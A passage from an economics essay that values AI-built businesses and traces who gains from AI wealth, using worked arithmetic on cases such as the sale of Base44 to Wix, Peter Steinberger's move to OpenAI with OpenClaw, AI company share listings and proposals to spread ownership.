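If the app's income of $25,000 a year fell by three quarters when its maker left, a buyer would get $6,250 a year. That income would be worth $62,500 if it never declined and $12,500 if it shrank by 40 percent a year.

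These figures are probably too pessimistic for a software product. The top owners in the study mostly ran mid-sized firms in industries that depend on skill, and a sudden death leaves no time to train a successor. Some owners may also retire because the business is already declining. An app that customers use without speaking to its maker should survive a planned sale better than a consultancy.

AI could make some small businesses easier to sell. If AI agents handle orders and complaints by following written instructions, the owner can pass those instructions on to a buyer. But a business that consists of written instructions and a rented model is easier to copy. On the figures above, an app that keeps its whole $18,000 profit after the sale, but whose profit then falls by 40 percent a year, is worth $36,000, less than the $62,500 for an app that loses most of its income when its maker leaves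 and then holds steady.

A buyer can also pay the owner to stay or, as Wix did when it bought Base44, make part of the price depend on later results.

### The sale of Base44

In June 2025, Wix acquired Base44 for an initial price of about $80 million, with further payments through 2029 if the business met certain targets (Wix, 2025). About $25 million of that initial price was for bonuses to keep Base44's employees. According to Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44*, the company had never raised outside money and had only six employees, all hired the month before. If the bonuses went only to those six people, the average bonus was more than $4 million.

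Griffin (2026), in *OpenAI called the One Person Company and three founders proved it*, reports that Maor Shlomo's company, Base44, made a profit of $189,000 in May 2025. At that rate, about $2.3 million a year, Shlomo would have needed about 35 years to accumulate $80 million by saving all the profit.

At a 10 percent discount rate, the formula values a steady profit of $2.3 million a year at $23 million. Wix paid $80 million for Base44, more than three times its value without growth. In the formula, growth is a negative fade rate, and the price makes sense if profit grows by about 7 percent a year forever, or much faster for a few years.

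Sacra's *Base44* estimates that Base44's annual recurring revenue (a year of subscriptions at the current rate) rose from a few million dollars at the sale to $59 million at the end of 2025 and $200 million in August 2026. By November it was approaching $250 million, as חביב ולדהורן (2026) reported in *ביצת הזהב של Wix מוכיחה את עצמה; והתפקיד החדש של ניר זוהר*.

This growth triggered the later payments. In the first quarter of 2026, Shlomo and some employees received $38 million in Wix shares, according to Globes' *Wix pays $38m earnout payments for Base44*. CTech's *Maor Shlomo's Base44 payday climbs to $150 million after latest Wix payout* reports another $41 million in the second quarter and a total of more than $150 million for Shlomo. The two payments and the initial $80 million add up to $159 million, but that includes the employees' bonuses and shares, so Shlomo's own total may be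 lower. Globes values the original deal differently, at about $92 million, with $18 million in cash near the signing and the rest dependent on targets.

Payment in shares also left part of the money at risk. Wix's share price fell 31 percent after its first-quarter results, which would have cut the value of a $38 million holding by about $12 million. By October the price had doubled from its low.

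How much Wix has gained is less clear. The investment bank Oppenheimer estimated that Base44 could be worth $1.5 billion, as חביב ולדהורן (2026) reported in *פיטרה ומזנקת*. That would be more than nine times what Wix paid for it. But Base44's gross margin was close to zero earlier in 2026, and Wix spent $173 million on marketing in the second quarter alone, 67 percent more than a year before. Wix made a net loss of $76.4 million that quarter, which CTech attributes partly to Base44's running costs and the payment to Shlomo.

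Wix has since replaced the general-purpose models behind Base44 with one of its own and expects a gross margin of about 60 percent in the second half of the year. On $250 million of revenue, that would leave $150 million a year before marketing. At a 10 percent discount rate, that income is worth $1.5 billion if it never declines and Base44 needs no advertising. Further growth could make up for a later decline and the cost of advertising, but for now Wix is spending more on advertising. In November it lowered its 2026 free cash flow target from a high-teens percentage of revenue to about 16 percent (EconoTimes, *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%*, 2026), mainly because of Base44's marketing and sales costs.

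Shlomo could hardly have paid for this advertising out of a profit of $189,000 a month. If he had kept the company and wanted it to grow as fast, he would have needed investors.

### What outside money costs a founder

Investors in a young company usually receive new shares, which reduces the percentage everyone else owns. This is called dilution. If a founder raises money several times and sells investors a fifth of the company each time, each round reduces the founder's percentage by a fifth.

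| Times the founder raises money | Founder's share | Founder's part of a $20 million sale | Sale price that gives the founder $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 1 | 80 percent | $16.0 million | $25.0 million |
| 2 | 64 percent | $12.8 million | $31.3 million |
| 3 | 51.2 percent | $10.2 million | $39.1 million |

If AI lets the founder skip the second and third investments, and the company sells for the same price, the founder's wealth is $16 million instead of $10.2 million. This is the most direct way a lower capital requirement makes founders richer. Medvi took no outside investment, so Matthew Gallagher did not have to share its profit with investors.

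However, the founder gains from each investment if it makes the company at least 25 percent more valuable than it would otherwise have been. Cursor's four founders each owned only 4.5 percent when SpaceX bought the company, but each stake was worth more than 30 times the initial price of Base44. A founder who avoids investors to protect their share may end up with less wealth because the company stays smaller.

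Startups also give shares to early employees, partly because they can't afford high salaries. A company that uses AI instead of those employees gives away fewer shares, so the founder keeps more, but people who might have become wealthy by joining early lose that chance. Gupta and colleagues found that the startups most exposed to AI mainly cut junior staff, who are probably the least likely to have other investments.

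### What OpenAI got from OpenClaw's creator

Peter Steinberger gave OpenClaw away under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying him. Fortune (2026) reported that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers. OpenClaw had no profit to put into the formula, but investors were interested in what it might earn later. Steinberger wrote that people kept asking how they could invest and that he could see OpenClaw becoming "a huge company". He did not want to run one, having already spent 13 years building another company.

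In February 2026, after meetings with OpenAI, Meta and xAI, Steinberger joined OpenAI. Griffin describes this as an acquisition of OpenClaw, but OpenAI announced only that it had hired Steinberger. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman as saying the software would "live in a foundation as an open source project".

According to OpenClaw, the foundation is now a US non-profit that promises to keep the MIT licence. OpenAI is one of its major donors. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions and leads a team inside OpenAI that works on OpenClaw. OpenAI therefore gained his work and probably some influence over the project, but it has no right to stop others from using the code. Nvidia offers a version of OpenClaw that runs on customers' own hardware, and Microsoft has used OpenClaw to build a product for businesses.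 These companies can profit from OpenClaw because they own chips, software and customer relationships that Steinberger did not have.

Neither Steinberger nor OpenAI disclosed his pay, though a source told Entrepreneur that it was well under $1 billion. The job also gives him a lot of computing power. By October he claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens in a month, as Cawley (2026) reported in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. He can use that computing power to build things, but he can't save or sell it, so it isn't part of his wealth. Any OpenAI shares in his pay would be part of it, because they are a claim on the company's future profit.

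In effect, Steinberger sold his future work, at a price that OpenClaw's success had raised. That can pay very well, but it is an unreliable plan for someone with no savings. According to a Dailymotion video, Steinberger had sold his earlier company for €100 million, so he could afford to lose $10,000 a month on a free product. Mark Zuckerberg also contacted him personally, which happens to few people who give software away.

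### Buying shares in AI companies

Most people will never start a company, but they can own part of one. Anyone with some savings could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, which develop their own AI models, but until 2026 few people could invest directly in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Trammell and Patel observed in 2025 that the Sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI but an American saving for retirement could not. Savers could own a little of these companies indirectly, for example through shares in Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI.

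Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other things that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can send experts to examine a company's technology before buying. Small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares, and the company has less reason to sell to them. Publishing the details would help small investors judge the company, but would also help its rivals.

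Stock-market listings in 2026 let the public invest in two more of the leading AI developers. Anthropic sold shares in November. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was trading at about $134 a share that month, according to the price list in FinancialContent's *Wix (WIX) reports Q3* (2026). Someone with a few hundred dollars can now buy a very small part of either company.

Savers who buy shares when a company lists pay a price that already includes much of the expected growth. If an early investor put $1,000 into a company worth $1 billion and it listed at $900 billion, the investor would have $900,000, ignoring dilution. For a saver who put in $1,000 at the listing to do as well, the company would have to reach $810 trillion, several times the world's yearly output.

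New shareholders also take on the risk that the profit fades. Peterson calculates that most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's value comes from cash expected more than ten years from now, which may never arrive if open-weight models stay only a few months behind. A stock market listing lets early investors and employees pass some of this risk to the public by selling shares.

A stock market listing doesn't help people who can't afford to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022, even indirectly through funds.

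### Proposals to spread ownership

Some proposals would give people shares without requiring them to save first. Others would help savers or would change how much a maker earns.

| Proposal | What it changes | Who gains little from it |
|---|---|---|
| A public fund that owns AI shares | Who receives part of the AI companies' profit | People in other countries |
| Shares for every employee | Who receives part of an employer's profit | People without an employer |
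| Letting small savers buy into private companies | Who can invest before a listing | People with no savings |
| Lower platform fees | How much of each sale the maker keeps | People with nothing to sell |

Sam Altman has suggested that the leading AI companies each donate 5 percent of their shares to a US public fund, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) puts OpenAI's own contribution at 1 to 5 percent. Citizens would share the returns without taxpayers having to buy the shares.

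At the valuations Peterson used, 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic together is worth about $91 billion, or roughly $270 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get about $11. The payment would grow if the companies did or if more companies contributed, but even a tenfold rise would make it only about $110 a year. A fund would have to own far more than 5 percent to replace a lost wage.

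The plan could also give the government conflicting aims, a concern Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A government that owns shares in the model suppliers loses money when it enforces rules that reduce their profit. If it let them charge more, the fund would gain, but part of the money would come from the app makers and users who pay for the models.

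An organisation with a public purpose can own a large stake in an AI company without the public receiving much soon. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025 percent of its holding. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so grants may rise later. Still, a public fund would need a rule for how much it pays out each year.

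The investor Mark Cuban wants companies to give shares to all their employees, from the chief executive to the janitor, according to Fortune. Workers would then gain when a company uses AI to cut its wage bill, as long as they keep their jobs or their shares. But this spreads ownership less widely as companies employ fewer people. If a $10 million company divides a tenth of its shares equally among 100 employees, each gets $10,000. If AI has already reduced the staff to two, each gets $500,000 and the other 98 get nothing. Employees who hold mostly their employer's shares can also lose their job and their savings together.

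The capital tax that Trammell and Patel favour applies after profits have reached their owners, so it doesn't matter whether an owner founded a company, inherited it or bought shares on the stock market.

Lower platform fees take effect much earlier. If the $30 app sells 1,000 copies a year, Apple's 15 percent commission costs the maker $4,500 a year. Without the commission, the app would be worth $45,000 more to a buyer who expected the profit to last, but only $9,000 more to one who expected it to shrink by 40 percent a year.
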